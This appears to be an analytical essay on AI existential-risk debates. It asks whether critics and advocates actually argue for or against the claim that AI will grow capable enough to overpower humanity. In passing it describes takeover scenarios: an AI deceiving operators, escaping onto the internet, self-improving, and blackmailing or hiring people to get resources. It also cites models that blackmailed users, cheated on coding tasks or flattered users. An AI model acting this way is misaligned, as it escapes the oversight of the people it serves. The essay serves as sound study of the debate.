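# The claim that AI will become capable enough to threaten humanity: why both sides are accused of avoiding it, and what a direct rebuttal would need

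## The argument and its claim about growing capabilities

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will kill all humans or permanently take away humanity's control over its own future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote well-known books about it in 2014 and 2019. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued the most pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the sceptics' case, identifies two main pathways in the literature. In the first, accidents or misuse cause the harm, for instance when somebody uses AI to create a lethal pathogen. In the second, which gets more attention, an AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests and people lose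 control of it.

A doom argument is any argument that advanced AI is likely, or likely enough to matter, to kill or permanently disempower humanity. Versions differ in wording and in the number of steps. Reduced to its parts, the argument about AI with goals of its own has five premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as true:

1. AI can far exceed human ability.
2. It will do so within a period that matters.
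3. That ability will be enough to overpower humanity.
4. The AI's goals will conflict with ours.
5. Nobody will stop it in time.

The first three make up the capability claim, which is that AI will become capable enough to threaten humanity, whatever its goals turn out to be. The fourth concerns alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The fifth covers what people might do with enough warning, such as passing laws, monitoring the systems or switching them off.

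Published versions of the argument divide it into premises differently. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" here means capable enough to threaten human survival, so the first premise contains the whole capability claim. The paper then lists four ways humanity could survive. Science may hit a barrier (a "technical plateau"), humanity may ban the research (a "cultural plateau"), the AI's goals may turn out harmless, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. On this account, a ban defeats the first premise because it keeps AI weak, as a scientific barrier would. But a ban is not evidence about what AI could become. It is clearer to put it under premise 5 and read the capability claim as a claim about what happens if nobody stops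 the research.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from six premises and assumes less capable AI than Yudkowsky and Soares do. The systems only need to outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion, and to make plans and understand what power would do for them. They need not be superintelligent, meaning much more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task. Showing that superintelligence is far away is therefore a stronger reply to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Carlsmith.

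### Direction, height, speed and sufficiency

The capability claim bundles together four claims that can come apart.

Direction is the claim that AI abilities are moving towards human level and past it. Height is how far past it they go, which depends on how much room a task leaves for improvement above human performance. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls this headroom. Tic-tac-toe has none, and AI probably can't forecast weather much further ahead than people do, because weather is chaotic. Grace guesses that the tasks that would matter in a contest for power have a lot of headroom, but says "it isn't obvious".

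Speed covers two questions that people often confuse: when AI will reach the dangerous level, and how quickly it will get there from roughly human ability. On the first, Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues think in terms of a few thousand years. When the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that humanity will build superintelligent agents, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, had to ask by what date. The blogger answered that it could be any time up to the very distant future, so two people can both say 90% and still disagree about most of what matters for decisions this decade.

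Sufficiency is whether AI's abilities would be enough to defeat us. Money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also bring power, and Grace objects that the usual argument assumes a difference in intelligence will eventually outweigh all of them. Carlsmith, who is worried about the risk, makes the related point that the success of a bid for power also depends on the opposition, which will probably have capable AI of its own. The height of ability needed also depends on how many AIs there are. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AIs, none more capable than a human, run large parts of the economy and the weapons systems. They call this "supernumerosity" and say it could end in humanity's destruction without any superintelligence.

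In late 2026 most of the serious disagreement is about the last three parts. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective" common among people who work on AI. People who hold it expect that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Each prediction has a direction, a speed and a scale. Williams leans towards scepticism but thinks the strongest sceptical arguments count only against the speed and the scale. If those arguments are right, the direction of each prediction is still correct, but AI will improve itself more slowly than the enthusiasts think, superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and the changes will come more gradually.

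This judgement covers only the arguments Williams knows of, and somebody may yet produce a good one against the claim that AI capabilities will keep growing. Such an argument would have to explain a lot of contrary evidence. Williams points to the thousands of unknown software flaws that AI systems found in 2026 and to the growing length of the tasks they can finish. Williams also cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic found in November 2026 with the company's model, Claude. Some objections that seem to deny this growth are also about its speed. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, has argued that scaling them up will not produce the ability to plan, and that general intelligence needs a fundamentally new design. Cappelen and colleagues answer that this may matter more for the next few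 decades than for the next few thousand years. They seem right about that longer timescale, but Marcus's argument matters much more to someone asking what AI will be able to do by 2035.

A sceptic can accept that AI is growing more capable and still doubt that it will become dangerous, because abilities can rise for decades and level off below the point of danger. Accepting the trend does rule out some comfortable positions, though. Sceptics who are responsible in Williams's sense concede that the enthusiasts may be right, and they don't dismiss present systems as fancy autocomplete or confidently predict that current methods are about to hit a wall.

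### The intelligence explosion is one route

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at that research. If this process is strong enough to keep progress accelerating, it is called an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the strong form of the idea, the singularity hypothesis, in which artificial agents become able to improve their own intelligence, do so at an accelerating rate, and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them.

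An intelligence explosion would make AI very capable very quickly, so it is easy to confuse with the claim that AI will become dangerously capable. Carlsmith distinguishes five possibilities: the rise to dangerous ability could be fast, faster than past trends would have predicted, concentrated in one group's hands, driven by feedback from AI research, or driven by a single system improving itself. Carlsmith assumes none of these and thinks serious risk can arise without them. Feedback loops can also peter out, so anyone who predicts an explosion needs to give a reason to expect one. Harms writes that the speed of the climb is "not load-bearing" even for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. AI could also become dangerous more slowly, through continued ordinary research or through AI systems gradually building up money and influence, which Grace lists as an alternative to rapid destruction.

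Refuting the intelligence explosion rebuts only part of the claim that AI will become capable enough to threaten humanity. Suppose someone gives that claim a 60% probability, with 40 of those percentage points coming from scenarios that include an explosion. Learning that no explosion can happen would lower their estimate by at most 40 points, and probably by less, because in some of those scenarios AI would still reach the dangerous level more slowly. Mathematical models of whether AI self-improvement accelerates or fades bear mainly on the same 40 points.

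### The two complaints

Sceptics complain, with some justification, that doom advocates assume the capability claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that the story of AI with hostile goals "typically assumes" AI as general as a human mind, or superintelligence. Grace's outline of the standard case begins "if superhuman AI systems are built", and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also begins with "if". A conditional argument is legitimate. Harms acknowledges that the book's argument is conditional, and separates its title claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider an easy call, from the question of whether humanity will build such AI soon, which they don't consider easy. But an advocate who moves from "if anyone builds it" to "we will probably all die" has to give reasons for premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 needs its own reasons too, since a system can be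 superhuman in the laboratory and still lose to humanity.

Doom advocates complain in turn that critics avoid the claim by discussing its proponents' motives, its tone or some other premise. Cappelen and colleagues observe that people's natural instinct on hearing a story of destruction is to point out how speculative it is. They propose to shift the burden by asking sceptics which survival story will come true and why. This works well for drawing out hidden assumptions, but it is more doubtful as a rule about who must prove what, because a list of survival stories can be incomplete and a sceptic can reasonably think that humanity will survive in some way nobody has listed. Advocates can fairly ask critics who claim to have answered the argument to say which premise their answer makes less probable, and by roughly how much.

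Both complaints concern sidestepping, which means making a doom argument, or replying to one, without giving reasons for or against the capability claim.

### A test for direct rebuttals

A direct rebuttal to the capability claim is an objection that, if entirely correct, would give us reason to think AI is less likely to gain the power to overwhelm us. What the AI would want is a separate question. Four common replies can serve as test cases for this definition.

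Some critics object that the argument distracts from present harms. If it does, newspapers, funders and governments may need to change what they focus on, but that would not change how capable AI will become. Thorstad gives a typical version of the objection, which is to concentrate on "better-evidenced issues such as bias", transparency and distortions of the labour market. The word "better-evidenced" suggests a direct rebuttal, that the evidence for the capability claim is thin, but making it would require going through that evidence and showing that it is.

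One reply to the argument is that AI companies profit from hype. They do have an interest in seeming to be on the verge of something enormous, which is a good reason to discount their word, but this matters only to the extent that someone was relying on it. Williams notes that the people who take the superintelligence perspective seriously include AI pioneers and forecasters with strong records, many of them outside the companies, and that the technology "verifiably works". A computer-checked proof, for example, is equally valid whoever profits from it. The companies' interest in hype is therefore no reason to think that progress will stop.

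The objection that alignment will turn out easy also fails the test, since an AI with excellent goals may be as powerful as anyone fears. It is still a good reply to the doom argument as a whole, because that argument needs all five of its premises to be true. A commenter on Harms's essay *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* says that the case for doom is mostly an "and", so the case against it is mostly an "or". A critic who attacks premise 4 and leaves the capability claim alone has avoided that claim but may still have refuted the argument.

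The reply that AI progress will stall below human level is a direct rebuttal, because if it is true, the capability claim loses most of its probability. Some remains, since a system below human level overall might still outperform the best humans at a few tasks that confer power, which is all Carlsmith's version of the claim requires. Anyone making this reply also needs to specify how long the stall would last. A ten-year stall would lower the probability of danger by 2040 but barely change the probability by 2200. They would also have to support the reply, since so far it is only an assertion.

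### What the premises do to the total

The argument depends on every premise being true, so its probability is the chance that the first premise holds, times the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows how quickly this product shrinks. If each of five stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Harms quotes and answers the review at length.

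The blogger's own figures give a much smaller number:

| What might save humanity | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 0.3 |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 0.3 |
| AI misbehaves early and people shut it down | 60% | 0.4 |
| Superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 |

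The numbers in the right-hand column multiply to 0.026, a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Only the first and last rows concern capability, and the first only partly, since the blogger's 10% includes the possibility of a global ban. Those two rows multiply to 0.72, while the middle three multiply to 0.036. The optimism in this famous argument is almost entirely about alignment and people's response to a scare, and the blogger accepts most of what the doom advocates say about capability.

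Changing only the two capability rows shows how much a direct rebuttal would matter. The middle column below keeps the blogger's other figures, while the right-hand column uses those of an imagined pessimist who thinks each of the three middle safeguards has a 90% chance of failing.

| Chance that AI gets built, and that it could win | Total, blogger's other figures | Total, pessimist's other figures |
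|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 3.6% | 73% |
| 90% and 80% | 2.6% | 52% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.04% | 0.7% |

Fully conceding the capability claim would change the blogger's estimate of the risk by only one percentage point. For the pessimist, the same premises make the difference between near-despair and a risk below 1%. But to get below 1%, the pessimist would have to give the whole capability claim a probability of less than about 1.4%, which requires much stronger doubt than "I have my doubts about superintelligence" expresses.

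Harms distrusts estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. Yudkowsky named the characteristic error of this method the multiple stage fallacy, and it has three parts. People don't revise their view of the world enough after supposing that the earlier stages have gone wrong. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the same end. They also tend to give every stage a middling probability, so anyone who lists enough stages can make anything look unlikely. The same method can make doom look likely. Harms calculates that if humanity has a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, the chance of doom over that period is 63%. The blogger defends the method on the grounds that each figure explicitly assumes the other safeguards have failed, and that people also go wrong by failing to multiply when they should. Carlsmith lists much the same problems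 with the method but multiplies anyway, arriving at about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070 in the original report and more than 10% a year later. Carlsmith treats such products as lower bounds, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premise were false.

Multiplying is valid if the figures are conditional, but the table above departs slightly from that condition by holding the middle rows fixed. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at avoiding detection, and rapid progress to leave less time for correction. Suppose the blogger became certain that AI will become very capable very quickly. The chance of catching it early might then fall from 60% to 30%, and the chance that it can't win from 20% to 5%. The total would be 6%, compared with 3.6% in the first row. An argument that progress will be slow could have the opposite effect. If it raised the chance of a successful shutdown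 from 60% to 80%, it would halve the blogger's total to 1.3% without changing either capability row. These shifts are invented, but they suggest that disputes about speed matter more than their place in premise 2 would indicate.

The capability claim also underlies more than one kind of catastrophe. Harms notes that Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of catastrophe through misuse at about 8%, three times the 2.6% for misaligned AI. Aligning AI perfectly with its user's wishes would eliminate the 2.6% but leave most of the 8%, since an obedient AI can help a user who wants to kill people. A convincing case that AI will never become that capable would reduce both risks. The case would have to be strong, because AI may need less capability to help a terrorist group cause a catastrophe than to defeat humanity on its own. Cappelen and colleagues therefore count a technical plateau as survival only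 if it leaves AI too weak to do either.

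## Whether each side avoids the claim in published debate

Both complaints can be checked against what people have said and written, but nobody seems to have counted how often critics or advocates avoid the capability claim. The closest thing to a count comes from *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a study of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Guests on the podcast's long interviews have included Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen.

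### Arguments on one podcast

The study's first version covered 463 transcripts and 408 speakers. Two language models separately broke each passage into conclusions and premises, both stated and unstated, and a third model reconciled the results. The models then paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for the roots of each disagreement, meaning clashes between premises that don't follow from an earlier clash. The revised analysis of September 2026 used 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic arguments and found clashing premises in 7,477 pairs.

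About 40% of the roots were disagreements over cause and effect, 26% over forecasts, 19% over facts, 11% over values and 4% over definitions. Because these categories group premises by kind, a forecast about regulation is counted with a forecast about capability, and the percentages don't show how much of the dispute was about capability. For a separate catalogue, which comes closer to showing this, Truong and colleagues had the models group the arguments by the mechanism each one described, then sorted the mechanisms by hand under five questions.

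| Question | Optimistic arguments | Pessimistic arguments |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge? | 21 | 35 |
| Can people engineer AI's motives and keep control of it? | 29 | 35 |
| Does the risk come from human misuse or from AI acting on its own? | 12 | 16 |
| Is advanced AI humanity's protector or its successor? | 20 | 16 |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 |
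| Total | 101 | 115 |

The totals exceed 87 and 106, apparently because some arguments are listed under more than one mechanism. About 20% of the optimistic entries and 30% of the pessimistic ones fall under the first question.

Of those 21 optimistic entries, 19 directly rebut the capability claim. The other two say that developers will add safeguards as the technology improves, which is a point about control. Ten of the 19 say there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and the rest include arguments that research runs into bottlenecks, that the necessary computing infrastructure takes years to build, and that AI would die out along with the civilisation that maintains it. Two more entries, filed under precaution, put general AI far in the future, bringing the total to 21 direct rebuttals out of 101. A generous reader could reach 29 by adding the arguments that rival AIs will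 hold each other in check, or that an AI takeover is more remote than nuclear war and climate change.

Only four of the 101 entries contain attacks on doom advocates' motives or psychology, though doom advocates often say that critics argue this way. The worry is attributed to male status anxiety in one entry, to something like religion in another, and to a century of robot fiction in the other two. Four more entries contain the argument that fear of doom leads to bad regulation or crowds out more concrete concerns. On this podcast, at least, critics who don't address the capability claim mostly dispute something else of substance, such as whether AI would have any drive to dominate.

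The pessimists are no better at addressing the claim. In their most common argument, with 14 entries, they assume that AI systems will become vastly more capable and explain why misaligned ones would push humanity aside. In another six entries, they assume that AI will quickly pass human level. They do give causes for the rise in nine entries (scaling, breakthroughs and sustained investment), and in ten more they point to systems that can improve or copy themselves. So about one entry in six offers some reason to expect dangerous capability, which gives the sceptics' complaint considerable support.

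These counts probably exaggerate the avoidance on both sides. The pace of AI development was the most common topic in the collection, with 427 entries against 209 for extinction risk. A guest might argue early in an interview that language models are near their limits and later dismiss doom, and the catalogue would not connect the two. The sorting is also unreliable. The study's first version traced the disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to whether people can control advanced AI at all. The revised version, using the same two interviews, traced it to three questions, the most consequential of which was whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. That moves the dispute from control to speed, so small differences in the table mean little.

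Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity, but neither gave a reason for thinking that a machine capable of killing everyone will or won't exist. Andreessen objected to the kind of argument being made, saying that claims of existential risk have no testable content and contradict themselves. Yudkowsky started from an AI that can deceive its operators and find security flaws, then described how it would get onto the internet and improve itself until it could kill everyone.

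### What critics argue in the press

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, philosophers reconstruct three of the short arguments that reach newspapers. They chose the ones they judged most popular, so the selection doesn't show how common each argument is. But they write out the premises, which makes it easy to see which premises concern capability.

None of the premises in the Distraction Argument addresses whether AI will become capable enough to threaten humanity. The premises are that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and shifts public discussion and legislation toward future risks. The paper finds little support even for the conclusion that such talk distracts from present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler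 explanation than warnings of extinction, and politicians kept passing laws about deepfakes.

The Argument from Human Frailty holds that AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice and poor regulation. It concludes that if we work on those failings, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. The paper points out that the argument doesn't address whether a superintelligent AI would be dangerous. But the argument seems to depend on a view about this, because its advice makes most sense if AI remains a tool.

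The Checkpoints Argument is that even if superintelligence is possible, people will have several chances to stop it. Steven Pinker's version is "don't build one", which is a claim about what humanity will choose and so belongs to premise 5. Blake Richards and colleagues argue instead that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy, chips and data centres until the whole economy was automated. This is a direct rebuttal even though they grant that superintelligence may exist, because they deny that intelligence would be enough to overpower us.

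The paper replies that a superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it would probably find ways to get resources without our help. This skips a step, because being better than anyone at planning doesn't by itself produce a chip factory, and Richards and the advocates disagree about how soon it could lead to one.

### Cegłowski's cats and emus

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer with a reputation for mockery, is a better test of the advocates' complaint. He gave a talk on why people should be sceptical of superintelligence. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) paraphrases it as 22 arguments, half "inside-view" and half "outside-view". Inside-view arguments are about AI itself, while outside-view arguments assess the belief that AI threatens humanity by other evidence, for instance who holds it and how similar beliefs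 have turned out.

Seven of the 11 inside-view arguments are direct rebuttals:

| Argument | Cegłowski's point, in MIRI's paraphrase | MIRI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking's cat | Stephen Hawking could not reliably predict or control a cat, so a superhuman AI without a body may not control people | An internet connection is enough to trade shares, hire people and rent computers |
| Einstein's cat | Einstein would get a cat into a carrier by strength, not intellect | It is easier to persuade, hire or blackmail a person than a cat |
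| Emus | Emus outmanoeuvred the Australian military in the 1930s | Repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, as with humans and rats |
| Actual AI | Current systems are fairly simple mathematics plus a lot of data, which is no recipe for self-improvement | This may be true, but the problem is important enough to start on now |
| Brain surgery | Nobody can operate on the part of their own brain that is good at surgery | Software can modify itself or build a better copy |
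| Childhood | Children need years of contact with the world to become intelligent | A year of data from Britain's health service equals about 50,000 years of one doctor's experience |
| Gilligan's Island | A lone genius can't do much, because power comes from civilisation | A data centre could hold many Einsteins who share whatever any of them learns |

Cegłowski engaged with the capability claim. His arguments about the cats, the emus and the lone genius concern sufficiency, and the other three in the table concern how far and how fast AI will improve. Of the four inside-view arguments not in the table, one is an objection to vague terms, two are about an AI's goals, and one is that people can't build a secure webcam, which if anything supports the doom argument.

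Cegłowski's arguments are mostly analogies, and MIRI has good answers to several of them. The emus won a short campaign, while humans have had centuries to move from clubs to traps and poison against rats. There are still plenty of rats, and MIRI concedes that human dominance over other species is imperfect. On current systems, though, it was MIRI that changed the subject. Cegłowski had said that existing methods don't look like a route to self-improving AI. MIRI replied that the work is worth starting early whether or not such AI is close, and added in a parenthesis, "Also, that may not be true." That remark has held up well, but in 2017 MIRI made it without giving a reason.

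### Newport's Tyrannosaurus

The best-known recent charge against the advocates concerns Yudkowsky's interview with the journalist Ezra Klein after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that he was astonished that Yudkowsky went straight to why a superintelligent machine would be bad without ever explaining how anyone would build one. Newport compares this to an hour-long talk at a bioethics conference on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker expects anyone to clone a dinosaur, and would want a better answer than "genetics is moving fast".

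This may be a fair description of one interview, but Newport's own account shows that it doesn't fit the advocates in general. Newport goes on to give their usual answer, recursive self-improvement, and calls it a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that excuses them from explaining how to build such a system. This is the different complaint that the advocates have a bad reason.

Newport also offers a direct rebuttal, arguing that nobody knows how to make current AI capable of building cutting-edge computer systems on its own, and that the best coding models struggle to get beyond simple demonstrations. Critics ought to make testable claims like these. The second has held up poorly, because in 2026 AI found security flaws and produced mathematical proofs that go well beyond simple demonstrations.

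Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, answered in a long comment under the post. Byrnes asks which of three things Newport believes:

- Superintelligence is impossible. Byrnes replies that human brains work by algorithms, even if nobody has discovered them yet. Running those algorithms on chips would allow speed and scale amounting to superintelligence, without any recursive self-improvement.
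- It is possible but almost certainly more than 20 years away. Byrnes thinks this is overconfident. Twenty years is enough time for several new approaches to AI, and even prominent sceptics of language models, such as LeCun and François Chollet, consider superintelligence plausible in that time.
- It may or may not arrive within 20 years, but there is no point in discussing it. Byrnes replies that people plan 20 years ahead for pensions and infrastructure, and much further ahead for the climate.

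Byrnes then changes the analogy to one in which tens of thousands of experts are spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. The optimists among them expect success in five years and the sceptics in fifteen, and some founders of the field think it might cause human extinction. In that case, Byrnes argues, a talk about fences would be sensible.

This argument gives Newport the explanation missing from the interview, without relying on the self-improvement loop that Newport objects to. It makes a stronger case that superintelligence is possible than that it is near. Another commenter pointed out that reading minds and uploading them should also be possible, since brains are physical, and that neither seems close. Byrnes considers anything from 20% to 80% a reasonable probability for superintelligence within 20 years and leans towards 50%. Those figures come mainly from the range of expert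 opinion, and the same commenter suspected that many of the experts were going on "vibes".

Newport and Byrnes also disagreed about a remark in the interview. When Klein brought up critics who think progress is stalling, Yudkowsky said something about telling "Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off the lawn. Newport took this to mean that only the original believers may join the discussion. Byrnes thought it referred to newcomers who have only heard of language models and conclude that if those can't reach superintelligence, nothing can. If Byrnes is right, Yudkowsky did give Klein an argument about capability, that researchers will look for another approach if this one stalls, but he phrased it as an insult and Newport missed the argument.

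About a year later, several Anthropic employees wrote that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. Newport says no one knows how to do it or whether it is possible, and that if it is, it is "many, many key technical innovations away". This is a direct rebuttal, but its support is thin. Newport says that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough, and dismisses self-improvement as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, but the age of an idea is weak evidence about whether it is about to work. It is also hard to know that many innovations are still missing if nobody knows how to build such a machine.

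One reader objected that the leading models scored at most 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, in early 2026 but had solved it by September. Another replied that benchmarks measure well-contained knowledge and are a poor guide to raw intelligence. This exchange addresses the capability claim more directly than the end of the post, where Newport calls the employees "far too weird" to act reasonably.

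### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make Andreessen's complaint about testability at greater length and more carefully. The three co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating human labour, and they begin by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world. They treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard statement of the case, and find many parables in it but almost no data. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable.

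Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, not for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current training methods produce AIs with alien drives, and cite models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are recognisably human, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better. When models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares say that this proves little, since training rewarded friendly behaviour and many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same argument would apply to a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, they say, but nobody suspects poison without specific evidence.

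They also reject the book's main analogy, which compares AI training to evolution. Evolution shaped human motives only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, so its control was coarse. Gradient descent, the method used to train AI models, adjusts every connection in the network. They think it resembles how a person learns from a culture, where upbringing predicts values fairly well.

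All of this is about the AI's goals, so none of it makes the capability claim less likely. The essay comes closer to disputing that claim when it responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that engineers must solve alignment while AI is still weak, because they get no second attempt once it is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. They expect AIs to spend time at intermediate levels of power, like that of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they think people can find and correct problems during that time. If they are right, the dangerous level will arrive more slowly and with more warning. But they never say that AI will stop at Microsoft's level. They also compare AI to generations of genetically enhanced humans who could eventually defeat everyone else with ease, which assumes that a gradual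 process can end in overwhelming power.

Bentham's Bulldog also attacked the book mostly on alignment. These are only two of its reviewers, but the book's conditional title encourages critics to accept the "if" and dispute the "then".

Several of the best replies appeared under a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter wrote that some dangerous behaviour may not show up until systems are very capable, so its absence now is weak evidence. The same commenter complained that critics call the set-up artificial when researchers do produce such behaviour in experiments. Another thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since one human being with superintelligence and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous enough. That is a good answer to the theory of human-like drives, because the theory is reassuring only if such drives are safe in something far more powerful than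 a human.

The cookie example is also weaker than it looks. We trust the co-worker because we know a lot about co-workers, including that almost none of them poison anyone. We have no similar record for AI systems that could overpower us, but we have a growing one for weaker systems, and Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory should predict what that record will show.

The capability claim meets their standard better than the theory of alien drives does. The claim that AI will be able to overpower humanity some day is close to unfalsifiable, since no amount of waiting refutes it. If the claim is that AI will be able to do so by 2035 unless somebody stops the research, it implies a good deal about the years before then, and a long halt in the growth of the tasks AI can complete would count heavily against it. Newport's claim that superintelligence is many innovations away is also nearly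 unfalsifiable until somebody says which innovations are needed or how long they should take.

### When motives and false alarms are evidence

Some of Cegłowski's outside-view arguments are that belief in superintelligence resembles a religion, comes with other bizarre beliefs and puts its believers at the most important moment in history. MIRI accepts that such things count for something at first, because people have often expected the world to transform soon and have nearly always been wrong. But it holds that once you have heard the arguments, you no longer need to give much weight to whether the speaker looked like a crank. For example, many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost.

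That seems right for an argument you can check thoroughly, but most people can't check this one, so their first impression still matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten claims this dramatic is true, and that arguments for true claims convince a careful listener 90% of the time. If arguments for false claims convince the listener 30% of the time, being convinced should raise the probability that a claim is true from 10% to only 25%. If they convince the listener just 1% of the time, it should rise to 91%. A computer-checked proof is close to the second case, but a long argument about machines nobody has built is much closer to the first. Someone who finds *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* persuasive can therefore still reasonably hold back from accepting its conclusion because earlier prophecies failed.

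As with AI companies and hype, a motive on either side of the debate is a reason to discount someone's word, but not to discount an argument or result that others can check. Mechanize's founders would find it inconvenient if AI were likely to kill everyone, but that doesn't answer their point about the genome. MIRI's reply lists eminent researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, to show that concern about AI looks respectable. By MIRI's own rule, a reader who has examined the arguments shouldn't give that list much weight either.

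Past false alarms are fair evidence when the comparison is close. The commenter who doubted Byrnes's figure of 20 years mentioned fusion power, which is repeatedly forecast to be 15 years away, and self-driving cars, which people in the 2010s expected to be everywhere by the 2020s. Both are better comparisons than UFO cults because they involve experts, money and working prototypes, but they are mainly evidence about when a technology will arrive. Newport lists cars that drive themselves through crowded cities among AI's real achievements, so the forecast was too early, but it would also have been wrong to conclude from the delay that the cars would never come.

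## Arguments about whether machines can far exceed human ability

Newport wanted to know why anyone expects a superintelligent machine to exist at all. Cegłowski thinks the fear of superintelligence is foolish, but his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) lays out the premises behind it before attacking them. The first premise, "the simple observation that thinking minds exist", is part of the answer to Newport and needs no forecast.

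### From brains to machines

The argument for possibility has four steps:

1. Human brains are physical objects, and they produce human intelligence.
2. Some machine could therefore do the work that brains do.
3. Nothing we know of makes the human level a ceiling.
4. People could copy such a machine, run it faster and make it bigger, none of which they can do with a person.

Few people in this debate dispute step 1. Step 2 is more open to challenge because it assumes that what matters about a brain is what it does, not what it is made of. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, complains that people who build AI rely on a view of this kind, computational functionalism, without having argued for it. Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with the philosopher Tim Crane, reports that Crane doubts chatbots have minds because a mind belongs to an organism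 with a point of view, while a language model may be answering hundreds of thousands of people at once.

The capability claim is about what machines can do, so it could be true even if Brock and Crane are both right about minds. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would be correct whether or not Claude had a point of view. To reject step 2 of the argument, a sceptic would have to name a useful ability that depends on living tissue or consciousness, and explain why a machine can't get the same results some other way.

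One argument for step 3 is that human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a data centre. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), adds examples of AI passing the human level without slowing down. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. In predicting protein structures, it spent little or no time at the level of top human experts.

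These cases prove that machines can exceed human ability at those two tasks, but they are weaker evidence about abilities in general. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing itself millions of times. Nobody can practise running a government that way. Some tasks also leave little room to improve on human performance, such as Grace's example of long-range weather forecasting.

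Step 4 is the one that sceptics most often overlook. Even *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists the advantages they claim for computers: speed, copying, perfect memory and the ability to modify their own design. Suppose a company trains one system that does research as well as a good human scientist. If the company runs 10,000 copies at ten times human speed, it gets 100,000 scientist-years of thinking every year. This requires a lot of chips and electricity, but no further discovery about intelligence.

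Many copies of a human-level AI working together would far exceed human ability at work that divides into many parts. They might not produce ideas beyond any human's reach, since they would share the same blind spots. Greater numbers also may not make up for limited skill, just as 10,000 average chess players voting on each move probably wouldn't beat the world champion. Making the model larger might help, since larger models have generally been better, but nobody can say in advance how far this trend will continue.

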